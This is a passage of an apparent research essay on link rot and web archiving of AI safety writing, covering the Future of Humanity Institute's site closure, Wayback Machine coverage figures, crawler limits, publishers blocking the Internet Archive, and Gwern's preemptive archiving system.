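The new website seems to date from the same weeks. The day after the closure, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Pablo, 2024), a post on the EA Forum, linked to the final report at an address on Squarespace, a website-building service. The address contains two codes in the same format as the one that dated the import of "Exploiting EDT" to the Alignment Forum. The start of one converts to 4 April 2024 and the start of the other to 13 April. These are probably the dates when someone set up the new site and uploaded the report. The address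 also includes an ordinary timestamp only 12 seconds later than the later code, so this reading is fairly safe.

Somebody may also have been saving the old site in bulk. The Wayback Machine made two of the snapshots that Sandberg cites 15 seconds apart on 7 April 2024, though a routine crawl could have done the same.

The landing page has changed since the closure. It now links to Ough's article, which describes the page and so must have been written after the page first appeared. One early news report on the closure, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, links its quotation from the statement to a snapshot of the page taken just after midnight GMT on 17 April. Readers can therefore check the quotation against the statement as it stood within hours of the closure.

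### Which papers survived

FHI's new site has a collection called *Archived Papers*, which contains 26 technical reports and 13 other papers that were "either unavailable elsewhere or very difficult to access". One of them is Stuart Armstrong's 2010 report on utility indifference. A commenter on Arbital's corrigibility page thought the page had described that method wrongly, and anyone trying to settle the disagreement would want to read the report.

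The publications list on the old Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) site named more than a hundred works. Most were also available from a journal, a conference or arXiv. Losing FHI's link to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, for example, does little harm.

The old list credited Jeffrey Ding's "Deciphering China's AI Dream" (2018) and "Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence" (2016), by Bostrom and two colleagues, to FHI and not to a journal. Neither is among the 39 papers in the new collection. The collection was meant for papers that were hard to find elsewhere, so these two may well be easy to find, but a reader who starts from the new site won't learn where to look. For Owain Evans's doctoral thesis, the old list said only "Available on request", so a snapshot of that entry doesn't include the thesis.

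The Future of Humanity Institute's new site doesn't reproduce the old staff pages, news items and grant announcements. It links instead to the Wayback Machine's snapshots of the old site, so readers can still see these pages wherever a usable snapshot exists.

Sandberg relied on the same snapshots to write the institute's history. An appendix to the final report traces FHI's stated mission through eight of them, from October 2005 to November 2020. The first version was about how technology might change human beings. By 2008 FHI was promising to bring "excellent scholarship" to big questions, a version Sandberg calls "blander", and by 2011 it was describing itself as the leading centre in its field. Sandberg's figures for FHI's early output, such as 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, come from a PDF that the report also cites through a snapshot. Sandberg cites a snapshot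 of the old site's updates page as evidence that FHI helped start Overcoming Bias.

At least two of Sandberg's footnotes still link directly to the old site, one for a 2011 conference on machine intelligence and the other for a grant to set up a research centre. Readers can paste these addresses into the Wayback Machine, but they have to know to do so.

Snapshots are less reliable for dating the start of a website. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* gives both the registration dates and the first snapshots of three sites that Bostrom ran before FHI:

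| Domain | Registered | First snapshot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| anthropic-principle.com | 30 August 1998 | 25 January 1999 | 5 months |
| future-studies.com | 30 August 1998 | 12 October 1999 | 13 months |
| analytic.org | 14 December 1998 | 28 November 1999 | 11 months |

Someone can register a domain name long before opening a site there, and an archive may not save a copy until long after the site opens. Each of these sites therefore opened at some point between its registration and its first archived copy, and anything that Bostrom posted and removed during that time may have left no public copy.

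It's unclear whether Oxford forwards any of the old addresses to the new site, since no test of individual addresses has turned up. After the closure, an editor of the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* entry replaced the link to the old site with one to the new, and added that "it seems like there's not much still there" at the old address. That suggests the old domain still led somewhere but not to the papers.

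### Copies of the final report

Within days, there were copies of the final report on the new site, in Oxford's repository and on Dropbox, a file-sharing service. The EA Forum Podcast (2024) lists a reading of Pablo's post and gives the Dropbox link as the post's source, while a mirror of the EA Forum has the Squarespace link. Pablo presumably replaced one link with the other.

Neither is a good link to cite. A Dropbox link stops working if the account owner deletes the file or stops sharing it. The Squarespace link belongs to Squarespace, so it could break if FHI's former staff moved the new site to another host, even if they kept the domain. The page on the new domain depends on somebody paying for the domain and the host, and FHI no longer has staff responsible for that.

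Oxford closed the institute, but the university's repository is probably the safest place for the report, because a library is meant to outlast the departments it serves. Repository addresses can change too. In a footnote on a paper about using backup copies to survive disasters, Sandberg gives an address at ora.ouls.ox.ac.uk, while current records are at ora.ox.ac.uk, so the repository has evidently changed its domain name. Both forms end with a long code for the individual item, so Oxford can forward old addresses by changing only the first part. The old addresses will work only as long as Oxford keeps forwarding them.

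### Old addresses of two reports

*Reframing Superintelligence* is the report by K. Eric Drexler that *Risks from Learned Optimization* discusses and links to on FHI's site. In it, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that advanced AI may develop as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task, and need not take the form of a single agent with goals of its own. Earlier, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, had set out what it would take to run a working copy of a human brain on a computer. Both reports had more than one address on the old site:

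| Report | Path on fhi.ox.ac.uk | Where the address appears |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | `reports/2008-3.pdf` | The report's own title page |
| Brain emulation | `brain-emulation-roadmap-report.pdf` | A page by Carboncopies |
| Drexler | `reframing/` | Oxford's repository |
| Drexler | `wp-content/uploads/Reframing_Superintelligence_FHI-TR-2019-1.1-1.pdf` | A copy of a 2019 book review |

Each of these addresses would need its own redirect. The review preserved as Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* links directly to the PDF, so its readers could still reach an error page if Oxford redirected only `reframing/`.

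Fixing the link in one of these places doesn't help readers who follow it from another. Carboncopies, which is working on an update to the brain emulation report, directs visitors to the old address for the 2008 version. Carboncopies or its readers would have to notice the problem and change the link themselves. Even the old FHI site's entry for Sandberg and Bostrom gives the address printed on the title page and doesn't mention another.

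The repository has a similar weakness. Its record for *Reframing superintelligence* preserves the full abstract, the date and the publisher, but gives FHI's old address as the publication website, so the link leads back to the closed site. For the brain emulation report, Sandberg links to the repository's record instead of the old site.

Both texts are safe for now because the new site has full copies. The brain emulation report there is an exact copy, so the recommended citation on its title page still includes the old address. Anyone who uses that citation today will put a link to the closed site into a new paper. The recommended citation for Drexler's report avoids this problem because it gives only the title, author, institute and report number. "Technical Report #2019-1" is easy to search for and will remain correct if the file moves.

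The file name in the review ends in "1.1-1" after the year, which could mean version 1.1 of the report. An author checking a page number from an older citation should therefore make sure the copy on the new site is the same version.

### Renamed and rebuilt sites

An organisation that stays open can still break its addresses. FHI kept the same domain for its whole life, but the snapshots in Sandberg's footnotes show at least four ways of storing a PDF there:

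| Year of snapshot | Start of the path | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | `Papers/` | First progress report |
| 2011 | `__data/assets/pdf_file/0003/19902/` | Report on the early years |
| 2014 | No folder | Survey on machine intelligence |
| 2017 | `wp-content/uploads/` | Report on existential risk and diplomacy |

WordPress uses the 2017 form. The numbers in the 2011 form probably came from earlier software that assigned them to files automatically. A new system would not use those numbers, so someone would have had to list the old addresses and match them to the new ones by hand. Sandberg mentions a major redesign in 2016, but these paths suggest at least one other change before it.

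In 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its website moved from singinst.org to intelligence.org. A reader with a reference from 2010 can't guess the new domain without knowing the organisation's history. Before the change, writers cited Yudkowsky's essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", about what an AI should aim for on humanity's behalf, at `upload/CEV.html`. MIRI later hosted it at `files/CEV.pdf`. A redirect that changed only the domain would have failed, because the folder and file type had also changed.

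No public list shows which old addresses MIRI forwarded and which it dropped. Any forwarded address will work only as long as MIRI keeps renewing a domain it stopped using more than a decade ago. This matters because many of the blog posts that Kirchner and colleagues collected came from MIRI's website, though not necessarily from the older domain.

Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Sandberg's report, written before the change, links directly to Open Philanthropy's website for a £1.6 million grant in 2017 and to a snapshot of FHI's own announcement for a £13.3 million grant in 2018. The rename does not affect the snapshot, but the link for the 2017 grant now works only if Coefficient Giving redirects it.

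That link's path names two of the funder's categories, "global catastrophic risks" and "potential risks advanced artificial intelligence", before the grant itself. This is evidence of how Open Philanthropy classified the work in 2017, but it also makes the link more fragile, because the funder could break it by reorganising its categories, even without changing its name. As with MIRI, no published check of the forwarding has turned up. The EA Forum's entry on FHI also cites Open Philanthropy's database for its total of more than $20 million in grants, so anyone checking that figure has to know the funder's new name.

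An organisation can also keep its old site at a new address. Partnership on AI's *Future of Humanity Institute* page is on a subdomain that begins with "old", and Bostrom keeps an early essay on predictions in a folder named "old" on a personal website. This preserves the pages with little work, and readers can see from the address that the content is out of date. Existing links still break unless the owner redirects them, because adding "old" changes every address.

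Sometimes only part of an organisation leaves, as when FHI's AI governance team became a separate body, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021. The team's 2020 response to a European Commission paper on AI is among the papers that FHI's former staff rescued. But Sandberg links to Ben Garfinkel's May 2021 report on cryptography at an address owned by Webflow, a website builder. If the Centre stops using Webflow, it can't redirect that address, and nothing in the address shows that the report once belonged to FHI.

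AI companies publish safety policies on their own websites, so a redesign could break those addresses too. No well-documented case has turned up.

### Deliberate removal and neglect

A dead link doesn't show whether someone meant to remove the page. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that, after considering how best to organise its research, Oxford had decided to close FHI. The statement doesn't mention the website. Oxford's repository was accepting FHI's reports in the weeks before the closure, so the university probably didn't want them to disappear. It seems more likely that the links broke as a side effect of the closure and that nobody was responsible for preventing this.

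Neglected pages can also stay online after they are out of date. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* page describes the institute as though it were still running, with new donors who "continue to support its work". The School, another part of the same university, had given FHI its first funding. A link checker would find nothing wrong with the page, but a reader would think that FHI was still open. The Partnership on AI page has the same fault and also gives fhi.ox.ac.uk as the institute's website.

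The removal of US government pages since January 2025 was deliberate and on a much larger scale. According to Axios' *Inside the Internet Archive's race to save federal webpages*, the Trump administration began removing and changing federal websites en masse. The lost pages covered subjects such as HIV prevention, climate change, the Navajo Code Talkers and the foreign aid agency USAID. Mark Graham, director of the Wayback Machine, told Axios that entire government websites had never before gone offline in large numbers. He thinks the amount of material removed or changed this time far exceeds all earlier losses since the web began.

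That is an informed judgement, not a count. Graham also pointed out that no list exists of every page the government has published, so nobody can calculate what share has gone. Chapekis and colleagues found that ordinary decay had already broken some links on government websites before these removals. Someone who finds a dead federal link therefore needs other evidence, such as an announcement or the date of the last good snapshot, before calling it a deliberate removal.

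None of the examples in Axios is an AI policy document, so they don't show what has happened to federal writing on AI. But the way the Internet Archive saved those pages would also affect AI policy documents. Its software captures more than a billion addresses a day, but it can't check every page each time someone edits it. If a document changed twice between visits, the middle version may be lost.

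In early 2026 the administration announced that the State Department was removing everything it had posted on X before President Trump's second term. Graham said that the Archive had done a "pretty good job" of saving posts from at least 250 embassy accounts, but had done less well with the videos and PDFs that went with them. Its staff then went back to look for the missing files. Governments often publish reports on AI as PDFs and announce them in short posts, so a historian could find an archived announcement but not the report.

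## What web archives save and what they miss

The Wayback Machine can save a page only if its software finds the page's address in time and can read the page's content. Alam and Graham (2025) report in *Lost, But Preserved* that it takes in more than 1.8 billion addresses a day. It still misses some pages and saves others without their comments or images.

### How a page gets in

Web archives collect some of their pages with a crawler, a program that works through a list of addresses. It saves each page and adds its links to the list, continuing until the list is empty. *Adapting the Hypercube Model to Archive Deferred Representations and Their Descendants* (Brunelle, Weigle and Nelson, 2016) describes this process in Heritrix, the Internet Archive's crawler. The crawler misses any blog post that is not on the starting list and that no saved page links to.

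The Internet Archive also uses feeds of new web addresses to save pages soon after they appear. Two of the feeds, Media Cloud and GDELT, track news coverage, and another comes from Wikipedia's public stream of edits. The Archive has also joined IndexNow, a system through which websites announce new or changed pages. These feeds are most useful for saving news stories and pages cited on Wikipedia. They probably help little with a small blog unless its software supports IndexNow.

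Anyone can also submit an address through the Archive's Save Page Now service. This is the surest way to save an obscure post, but someone has to think of doing it while the post is still online.

Whether an archive saves a page can depend on how often it crawls the site. Brunelle and colleagues give the example of a social media site that the Archive was crawling twice a day in 2014. Ukrainian separatists posted there that they had shot down a military cargo plane. The plane was actually a passenger jet, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The separatists deleted the post, but a crawl had already saved it. A weekly crawl would probably have missed it.

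Alam and Graham list the main obstacles to archiving. Logins and paywalls hide a page's text from crawlers, and some sites refuse automated visitors or limit how many pages they can request. Others show different content in different countries. Some pages appear only after a visitor fills in a search form, so a crawler has no link to follow. The Archive also has limited money and equipment. A crawler was unlikely to capture the Facebook post that Scott Alexander answered in his essay on niceness, since Facebook shows many posts only to people who have logged in.

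### Comments that need a click

An archived snapshot of a web page may look complete but lack whatever the page's scripts, the small programs that run inside it, would have loaded later. Long forum threads are especially vulnerable to this loss.

On the old LessWrong, a thread with more than 500 comments showed links such as "load more comments (10 replies)" in place of some branches. When a reader clicked one, a script requested the missing replies from LessWrong's server and inserted them into the page. A crawler that doesn't click saves the page with the link but without those replies. Clicking the link in the snapshot usually loads nothing, because the archive never saved the server's response.

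To save a whole LessWrong comment thread, a crawler would sometimes have had to keep clicking until no "load more comments" links remained. In *Bug*, a user complained that the "Load all comments" link didn't work, but another user tried it and found nothing wrong. The first user then worked out that the link did load the missing branches, including one of 61 replies, but that those branches had "load more comments" links of their own.

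Some of the hidden replies may have their own snapshots, because every comment on the old site had a separate address. But a crawler would have needed to find that address elsewhere, for example in a later post that quoted the comment.

Brunelle and colleagues measured how much material of this kind archives miss. They collected 440 pages by trying random links from Bitly, which shortens web addresses. On 303 of the pages, scripts loaded more files after the page first opened. The researchers had a program click buttons, move the mouse over menus and so on, then looked for each new file in web archives. They found no archived copy of 12 percent of the files that loaded with the page, 92 percent of those that appeared after one action, and 96 percent of those that took two.

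These percentages overstate what a reader would miss. The ten most common files, mostly from advertising and visitor-tracking services, made up 22 percent of all the new files. But a forum's hidden replies load the same way as advertisements, so a crawler that misses the advertisements will also miss the replies.

Clicking everything is possible but slow. The researchers estimate that Heritrix alone would crawl the 440 pages in about 17 minutes. One round of actions would find 13 times as many files but take nearly eight hours, and a second round would bring the total time to more than eleven hours. An archive that takes in over a billion addresses a day can't spend that long on each page.

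Libraries and other institutions that choose which pages to save can take more care with them. Many use Archive-It, a subscription service run by the Internet Archive. For pages with "Load More" buttons, Archive-It recommends a crawler that works through a real browser. It also suggests saving the later parts of a list separately if they have their own addresses. Even browser-based tools need frequent repair. In *Not all comments in a facebook post are archived*, a user of the browser-based tool Browsertrix set it to wait two minutes for a Facebook post to load and still lost some of the comments. The reply was that the tool's routines for social media sites "break often" because the sites keep changing their design.

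In *I'm not sure how feasible capture is*, Reyes Ayala studies support requests from Archive-It's customers and argues that the design of some websites makes them harder to archive. LessWrong's newer software is an example. In June 2020, snapshots of posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which shares its code, did not display properly in the Wayback Machine. A LessWrong developer explained that the archived pages tried to run the site's script, which then called servers that didn't exist. Developers at both sites suggested archiving the GreaterWrong versions instead, because those displayed correctly. Anyone who finds a broken snapshot of a post from those years may find a working one under GreaterWrong's address.

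A snapshot can also be wrong without looking broken. In *Make Discourse play nice with the Wayback Machine*, a user of Discourse, a popular forum program, describes trying to archive an old announcement that was still online. The snapshot read "Oops! That page doesn't exist or is private", so a later reader would naturally assume that somebody had deleted the announcement. On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia covered its pages with a black screen to protest against a US copyright bill. A script drew the screen, so the Internet Archive's snapshot from that day shows an ordinary Wikipedia page. Brunelle and colleagues also warn that a script in an old snapshot can fetch material from the live web, producing a page that combines two dates and never existed in that form.

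### The 2026 recount of Pew's addresses

In April 2026 the Internet Archive published the results of looking up the Pew study's addresses in the Wayback Machine. It had 5.4 million of them, including the links from news sites, government sites and Wikipedia as well as the million general pages.

| | In the Wayback Machine | Not in the Wayback Machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Live** | 56% (preserved) | 18% (endangered) | 74% |
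| **Dead** | 16% (rescued) | 10% (vanished) | 26% |
| **Total** | 72% | 28% | 100% |

The Wayback Machine had about three-quarters of the live pages (56 of 74) but only about three-fifths of the dead ones (16 of 26). If dead pages were as likely to be archived as live ones, about 7 percent of the addresses would be both dead and unarchived (0.26 × 0.28), instead of 10 percent. Part of the reason for the gap is that crawlers have little time to find a page that dies young, while a page that stays online can still get its first snapshot years later.

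Older pages did worse. Of the general pages from 2013, 38 percent were dead, and the Wayback Machine had 38 percent of those. That means it rescued about 15 percent of all the 2013 pages, by the Internet Archive's figure, while nearly a quarter vanished. The opening summary of the Archive's post says it rescued 15 percent of the *dead* pages, and the Archive has repeated this elsewhere, but the detailed results don't support it.

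About half of the dead pages in Pew's general sample from 2013 to 2023 were in the Wayback Machine. Nearly all the dead pages from the last three years of that period were there, but Pew had drawn the sample from Common Crawl, and the Archive had recently added Common Crawl's collections from those years. The higher share therefore doesn't show that the Archive's crawlers had improved.

A crawler had already found every general page in the recount's sample, so the sample could not include a post that no crawler reached. The true share of vanished pages on the web is probably higher than one in ten. The Archive's test of links from 2013 New York Times articles has a similar bias. It found 96 percent of the dead links in the Wayback Machine, but all the links came from archived articles, and crawlers follow links. Garg and colleagues drew their sample from the Wayback Machine's index, so every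 dead page in it counts as rescued.

The recount also counted soft 404s as live, which makes the results look better than they are, and left out smaller archives, which makes them look worse. Other archives can add many snapshots of a famous page. Alam and Graham found about 19,000 snapshots of the Smithsonian Institution's home page, about 13,300 in the Wayback Machine and the rest in ten other archives. An obscure blog is unlikely to be in so many archives.

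Figures for the early web are scarcer. *Archiving URLs* mentions someone who checked bookmarks from 1997 by hand and found 91 percent of them dead. Only half of the dead pages were in the Internet Archive or similar archives, so about 45 percent of the bookmarked pages were lost. One person's bookmarks are a small sample, but they were pages that someone had wanted to keep.

Readers who reach a dead link may not think to look for an archived copy. Bots have repaired more than 30 million broken links on Wikipedia and hundreds of other wikis, many by pointing them to archived copies. But someone reading the reference list of an old paper usually has to paste each dead address into the Wayback Machine by hand.

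### Which pages archives favour

Archive coverage varies widely between kinds of page, which an average rate doesn't show. *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues, 2012) compared four samples of 1,000 addresses each around the end of 2010. The samples came from DMOZ, a web directory edited by volunteers; recent bookmarks on Delicious, a site where people shared links; search engine results, selected by a method meant to avoid favouring popular pages; and random Bitly links.

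| Source of addresses | In no archive | In the Internet Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Delicious | 2.5% | 41% |
| DMOZ | 9.3% | 78% |
| Search engines | 22.5% | 17% |
| Bitly | 64.8% | 7% |

The two columns differ so much because Ainsworth and colleagues counted search engines' temporary copies. Google and Bing kept these for a month at most, and Google no longer offers them to the public. The right-hand column is therefore the better guide today to what the archives of that time preserved, though it understates how many then-recent pages they had saved. New captures took between six months and two years to appear in the Wayback Machine, which probably explains much of the low figure for Delicious.

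Ainsworth and colleagues noticed that people had chosen the addresses on DMOZ and Delicious, whereas search engines find pages automatically. They concluded that public interest in a page is a major influence on whether anyone archives it. The Internet Archive also used DMOZ as a starting list for its crawls. Age must have helped too, since some of the DMOZ addresses went back to 2000. The researchers found a positive but mostly weak correlation between the number of snapshots of a page and the number of links to it. It ranged from 0.25 for the search engine sample to 0.63 for Bitly, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly.

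*Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language* (2013) reports that the Internet Archive held nearly everything the other archives did, but national archives matched or beat it on their own countries' domains. Iceland's archive, for instance, did well on addresses ending in .is. A dead blog on a national domain is therefore also worth looking up in that country's archive.

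Uneven coverage can distort a history of a debate. Suppose a debate had 100 famous posts and 100 obscure ones, and 95 of the famous posts and 50 of the obscure ones survive. Famous posts would make up about 66 percent of what a historian finds, although they were only half of the debate.

The real gap could easily be wider. If the famous posts survived at the Internet Archive's rate for DMOZ and the obscure ones at its rate for the search engine sample, the apparent split would be 82 to 18. These rates are for general web pages in 2010, and nobody has published equivalent rates for AI safety blogs. But a historian who found that a few well-known writers produced most of the early posts on AI risk would have to ask how much of that finding was due to which posts the archives saved.

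If the historian knew the survival rates, they could correct the count by dividing 95 by 0.95 and 50 by 0.5, which gives the original 100 of each. But this wouldn't recover what the lost posts said, including any objection that nobody else made.

### Archives that close or move

A snapshot is also a web page, so its address can break too. WebCite, an archive where scholars could submit a page and cite the copy, stopped accepting new pages in 2019. This may not matter much for well-known pages, but for pages that few people link to, a small archive that saves what its users ask for can be nearly as useful as a huge one. In the Bitly sample that Ainsworth and colleagues tested, WebCite had copies of 58 of the 1,000 addresses, and the Internet Archive had only 70.

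In *Where Did the Web Archive Go?*, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2021) tracked 16,627 snapshots in 17 web archives for 14 months from November 2017. The collections of the national archives or libraries of Canada, Ireland and Northern Ireland moved during that time. Perma.cc, which Harvard's law library created to give scholars permanent links, changed its addresses in early 2020. None of the four redirected old snapshot addresses to the new ones. The researchers could not find 20 of the 1,981 affected snapshots, and another 517 came back with a different date, status code or original address.

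Many of those 517 changes were trivial, but others were not. More than half of the altered snapshots from Northern Ireland differed in date by less than 11 seconds. But a request for Canada's copy of a US health agency's home page from February 2006 now led to a copy from October with different content, so anyone citing that snapshot as evidence of what the agency published in February would have been citing the wrong page.

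Canada's old snapshot addresses all redirected to the archive's home page, so a link checker would have reported them as working. The new archive then went offline in April 2020 and was still unavailable when the paper appeared. Ireland's collection moved twice, and by August 2018 an apparent spam site had taken over the domain of its first host, the European Archive. Old links to these snapshots therefore carried the same risk as links to an abandoned blog.

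Aturban and colleagues could find most of the moved snapshots because each snapshot's address contained the original page's address and the capture date. Often they only had to replace the first part of the snapshot's address. Perma.cc's current links contain only a short code, such as `T8U2-994F`. If Perma.cc closed, a reader with only the code could not tell which page it referred to, so a citation should also give the original address.

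archive.today raises a different problem, because nobody outside knows who runs it. It has been useful to AI safety readers, one of whom linked to its copy of "Exploiting EDT" when the Agent Foundations Forum's redirect failed. According to The Irish Times, the FBI issued a subpoena concerning the site in 2025. Wikipedia has since asked its editors to stop linking to it, citing concerns about botnets, link spam and how its operator runs it. Its snapshots may be perfectly accurate, but readers have little basis for trusting them and no idea how long they will last.

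Even a reputable archive can't prove that a page once looked a certain way. Michael Nelson, who worked on the study of moved archives, warned in a talk that people could use web archives to put fakes into the historical record. A reply on DSHR's Blog (2020) accepts the danger but points out that web archives are websites like any other, and that readers shouldn't take anything on the web at face value. When a quotation is disputed, two snapshots from independent archives are much better evidence than one.

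### Sites that block the Internet Archive

Since 2025, a growing number of websites have blocked the Internet Archive. Reddit announced a block that year. The New York Times followed in late 2025 with what Mark Graham of the Wayback Machine called a "hard block", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. In April 2026, Fortune cited a count by Wired of 241 sites that denied access to the Archive's crawler. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) cites a May count by Nieman Lab, a journalism publication, of more than 340 local US news outlets that were limiting access. The two counts cover different groups of sites, so they don't measure growth between April and May.

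Most of the publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive without paying. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* quotes the New York Times as objecting to "unfettered access to Times content" through the Wayback Machine. Robert Hahn of the Guardian was more worried about the Archive's API, which lets software request data in an organised form. Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* notes that he considered the Wayback Machine itself "less risky". The Financial Times blocks all outside bots, including those of AI companies and the Archive, from its paywalled articles.

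Some sites have other motives for blocking the Internet Archive. The Baltimore Banner told Nieman Lab that it was concerned about chatbots citing the wrong source for its reporting, according to Hackaday (2026). Reddit sells its users' posts to AI companies, and Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* argues that Reddit blocked the Archive to protect that business.

Graham replied in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the publishers' concerns were "understandable, but unfounded". He wrote that the Wayback Machine is for human readers and that its staff filter traffic, watch for new kinds of scraping and limit how fast visitors can request pages. The Archive also restricts bulk downloads and works with Cloudflare to monitor bots. Graham said the Archive was working with publishers on further technical measures, and warned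 that the blocks would deprive journalists and researchers of evidence.

The evidence of scraping is mixed. Andrew Deck, one of the reporters who broke the story, said none of the publishers he spoke to could name an AI company that had taken their articles from the Wayback Machine. But Reddit said it had confirmed cases of AI companies scraping its data there, and The Next Web cites a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found material from the Internet Archive in major AI training datasets, so "unfounded" seems too strong. The Archive's limits may well prevent large-scale copying now, but a publisher in a lawsuit over AI training has some reason not to rely on them.

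A block also has drawbacks. It can't remove articles from datasets that AI companies already have, and it leaves the publisher with the only full record of its own work. Publishers keep their own archives, but an outside copy lets readers check whether an article changed after publication. Publishers' archives also have gaps. Graham recalled a senior researcher at the New York Times telling him that the paper had used material from the Wayback Machine that it couldn't find in its own files.

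The reported blocks mainly affect news sites and Reddit, not AI safety blogs or forums such as LessWrong. Archives are therefore more likely to lack what a post was responding to, such as a newspaper article about AI, than the post itself. Readers would then have only the blogger's quotations, as with the Facebook post that Scott Alexander answered.

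## Personal archives and community mirrors

Anyone who links to a page can keep a copy of it. A browser can often open pages that refuse a crawler, and the person saving the page can immediately check the copy. The best-documented personal archive belongs to Gwern, whose essay *Archiving URLs* describes two systems. The first repaired links after they broke, and the second copies pages beforehand. LessWrong's readers have built other ways to read the forum, but some that look like backups depend on LessWrong's own servers.

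### Gwern's first system

Before 2020, one script collected the addresses of pages that Gwern had recently visited, and another extracted the outgoing links from the text files behind Gwern.net. A filter dropped addresses that weren't worth saving, such as Google searches, and the rest joined a queue. A program called archiver took them one at a time, submitted each page to the Internet Archive and WebCite for saving, and downloaded a copy to Gwern's disk.

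Without filtering, the archiving queue would have been unmanageable. Gwern's browser recorded 2,370,111 visits between February 2014 and April 2017, about 2,055 a day. Filtering and removing duplicates left 39,523 addresses, about 34 a day. WebCite accepted roughly one request every 25 seconds, so submitting the unfiltered list would have taken more than fourteen hours a day. Storage was a much smaller problem. Gwern estimated that a year of browsing took up 30 to 50 GB, which cost no more than $2 to store at the 2011 price of 4 cents a gigabyte.

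A link checker listed the broken links on Gwern.net once a month. For each one, Gwern then looked for the page at a new address, linked to an archived copy, or published a locally saved copy. Robert Bradbury's 1999 paper on "Matrioshka brains", hypothetical computers built around a star, had disappeared from its original site, and Gwern knew of no other copy online. Gwern.net now hosts it as a PDF.

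A private copy is weak evidence, because its owner could have edited it. Gwern therefore uses Bitcoin's public record to timestamp the files, which proves that a file existed by a certain day and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the website ever displayed that text, because a forger could alter a page before timestamping it. A snapshot from an independent archive is still better evidence for a disputed quotation.

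Repairing broken links became harder as more sites added paywalls or redirected dead addresses to their home pages. Around 2019, while waiting for the Wayback Machine to load during a long search, Gwern realised that saving the page in the first place would have taken half a minute.

### Copying pages in advance

In February 2020 Gwern switched to preemptive archiving, which means copying a linked page while it still works. The software that builds Gwern.net now goes through these steps for each link:

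1. If the link is on a list of pages that Gwern can't or shouldn't copy, leave it alone.
2. If a copy already exists, point the published link to the copy and keep the original address in the page's code.
3. If there is no copy, check when the software first saw the link. If that was within the past 60 days, do nothing yet.
4. Otherwise, make a copy, unless this build of the site has already copied 12 pages.
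5. If the address leads to a PDF, download it and make its text searchable. If it leads to a web page, open it in Chrome with a tool called SingleFile, which runs the page's scripts, loads its images and saves everything as one file.
6. Open the original and the copy in a browser for Gwern to check.

If the copy is bad, Gwern can make another, find a different address for the page or add it to the list of exceptions. Checking takes 10 to 60 seconds per page, and Gwern does about ten pages a day.

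Gwern doesn't explain the waiting period in the essay, but it presumably gives authors time to correct their pages. It was originally 120 days, and Gwern cut it to 90 and then 60 because too many pages died or went behind paywalls before it ended. In the Pew study, 8 percent of pages from 2023 were dead after about half a year, which suggests that two or three percent would still be lost in 60 days. The loss is probably smaller for pages that an author has chosen to link to.

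On 9 March 2023 the collection covered 14,352 links and took up 47 GB, or about 3.3 MB per link. The essay still gave those figures in September 2026, and no newer ones have turned up. If Gwern kept adding ten pages a day, the collection would have reached about 27,000 links and just under 90 GB by then. When planning the system, Gwern had expected even 100 GB to cost almost nothing extra.

Links to arXiv papers usually point to the summary page, so Gwern's software copies the PDF instead. Gwern.net's preview windows fetch LessWrong posts through an API, as they do for Wikipedia articles, so Gwern may have no local copy of many of the forum posts that Gwern.net links to.

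### When copying everything pays

According to *Archiving URLs*, copying every page is worthwhile if fixing a dead link is more than two to three times as hard as copying a live one. Whether that is right depends on how many links will break. Let c be the time needed to copy a page, R the time needed to repair a dead link, and p the chance that a link breaks while the author still cares about it. Copying everything saves time if

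c < pR, or equivalently R/c > 1/p.

A threshold of two to three therefore corresponds to between a third and a half of the links breaking. Losing that many takes 8 to 14 years at 4.7 percent a year, the average for Pew's 2013 sample, and 13 to 23 years at 3 percent a year, the lowest rate in Gwern's forecast for 2070. The rule suits a site whose author plans to maintain it for a decade or more.

Suppose a site has 1,000 links, and that copying a page takes 35 seconds, the middle of Gwern's range. Gwern gives no average repair time, so suppose it is three minutes. At a loss of 4.7 percent a year, the two approaches compare as follows:

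| Years | Links broken | Time to repair them | Time to copy all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 4.6 hours | 9.7 hours |
| 4.5 | 19% | 9.7 hours | 9.7 hours |
| 10 | 38% | 19 hours | 9.7 hours |
| 59 | 94% | 47 hours | 9.7 hours |

This leaves out the time needed to write the software. Copying would save about 33 seconds per link over ten years, so if the software took 40 hours to write, the site would need about 4,300 links to make up that time. Gwern has far more. A blogger with a few hundred links would do better to use someone else's script or save pages by hand.

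Other omissions make copying look worse than it is. Some dead links can't be repaired, and in the Internet Archive's recount, 10 of every 26 dead pages had no snapshot in the Wayback Machine. If the author would spend an extra ten minutes to avoid losing such a page, the average loss per broken link rises from 180 seconds to about 410, and copying makes up for the time it takes in less than two years.

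Link checkers also miss content drift, but a saved copy keeps the text the author cited. Macgregor and Davidson describe a 2017 study of doctoral theses in which Massicotte and Botter found link rot in 23 percent of references and put content drift at about 50 percent.

The inequality also assumes that the same person makes both the copies and the repairs. Scott Alexander rarely rereads old posts, so copying the pages he links to would save him little repair time. His readers would get the benefit. This is probably one reason so few authors have a system like Gwern's.

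### Repairing a link by lookup

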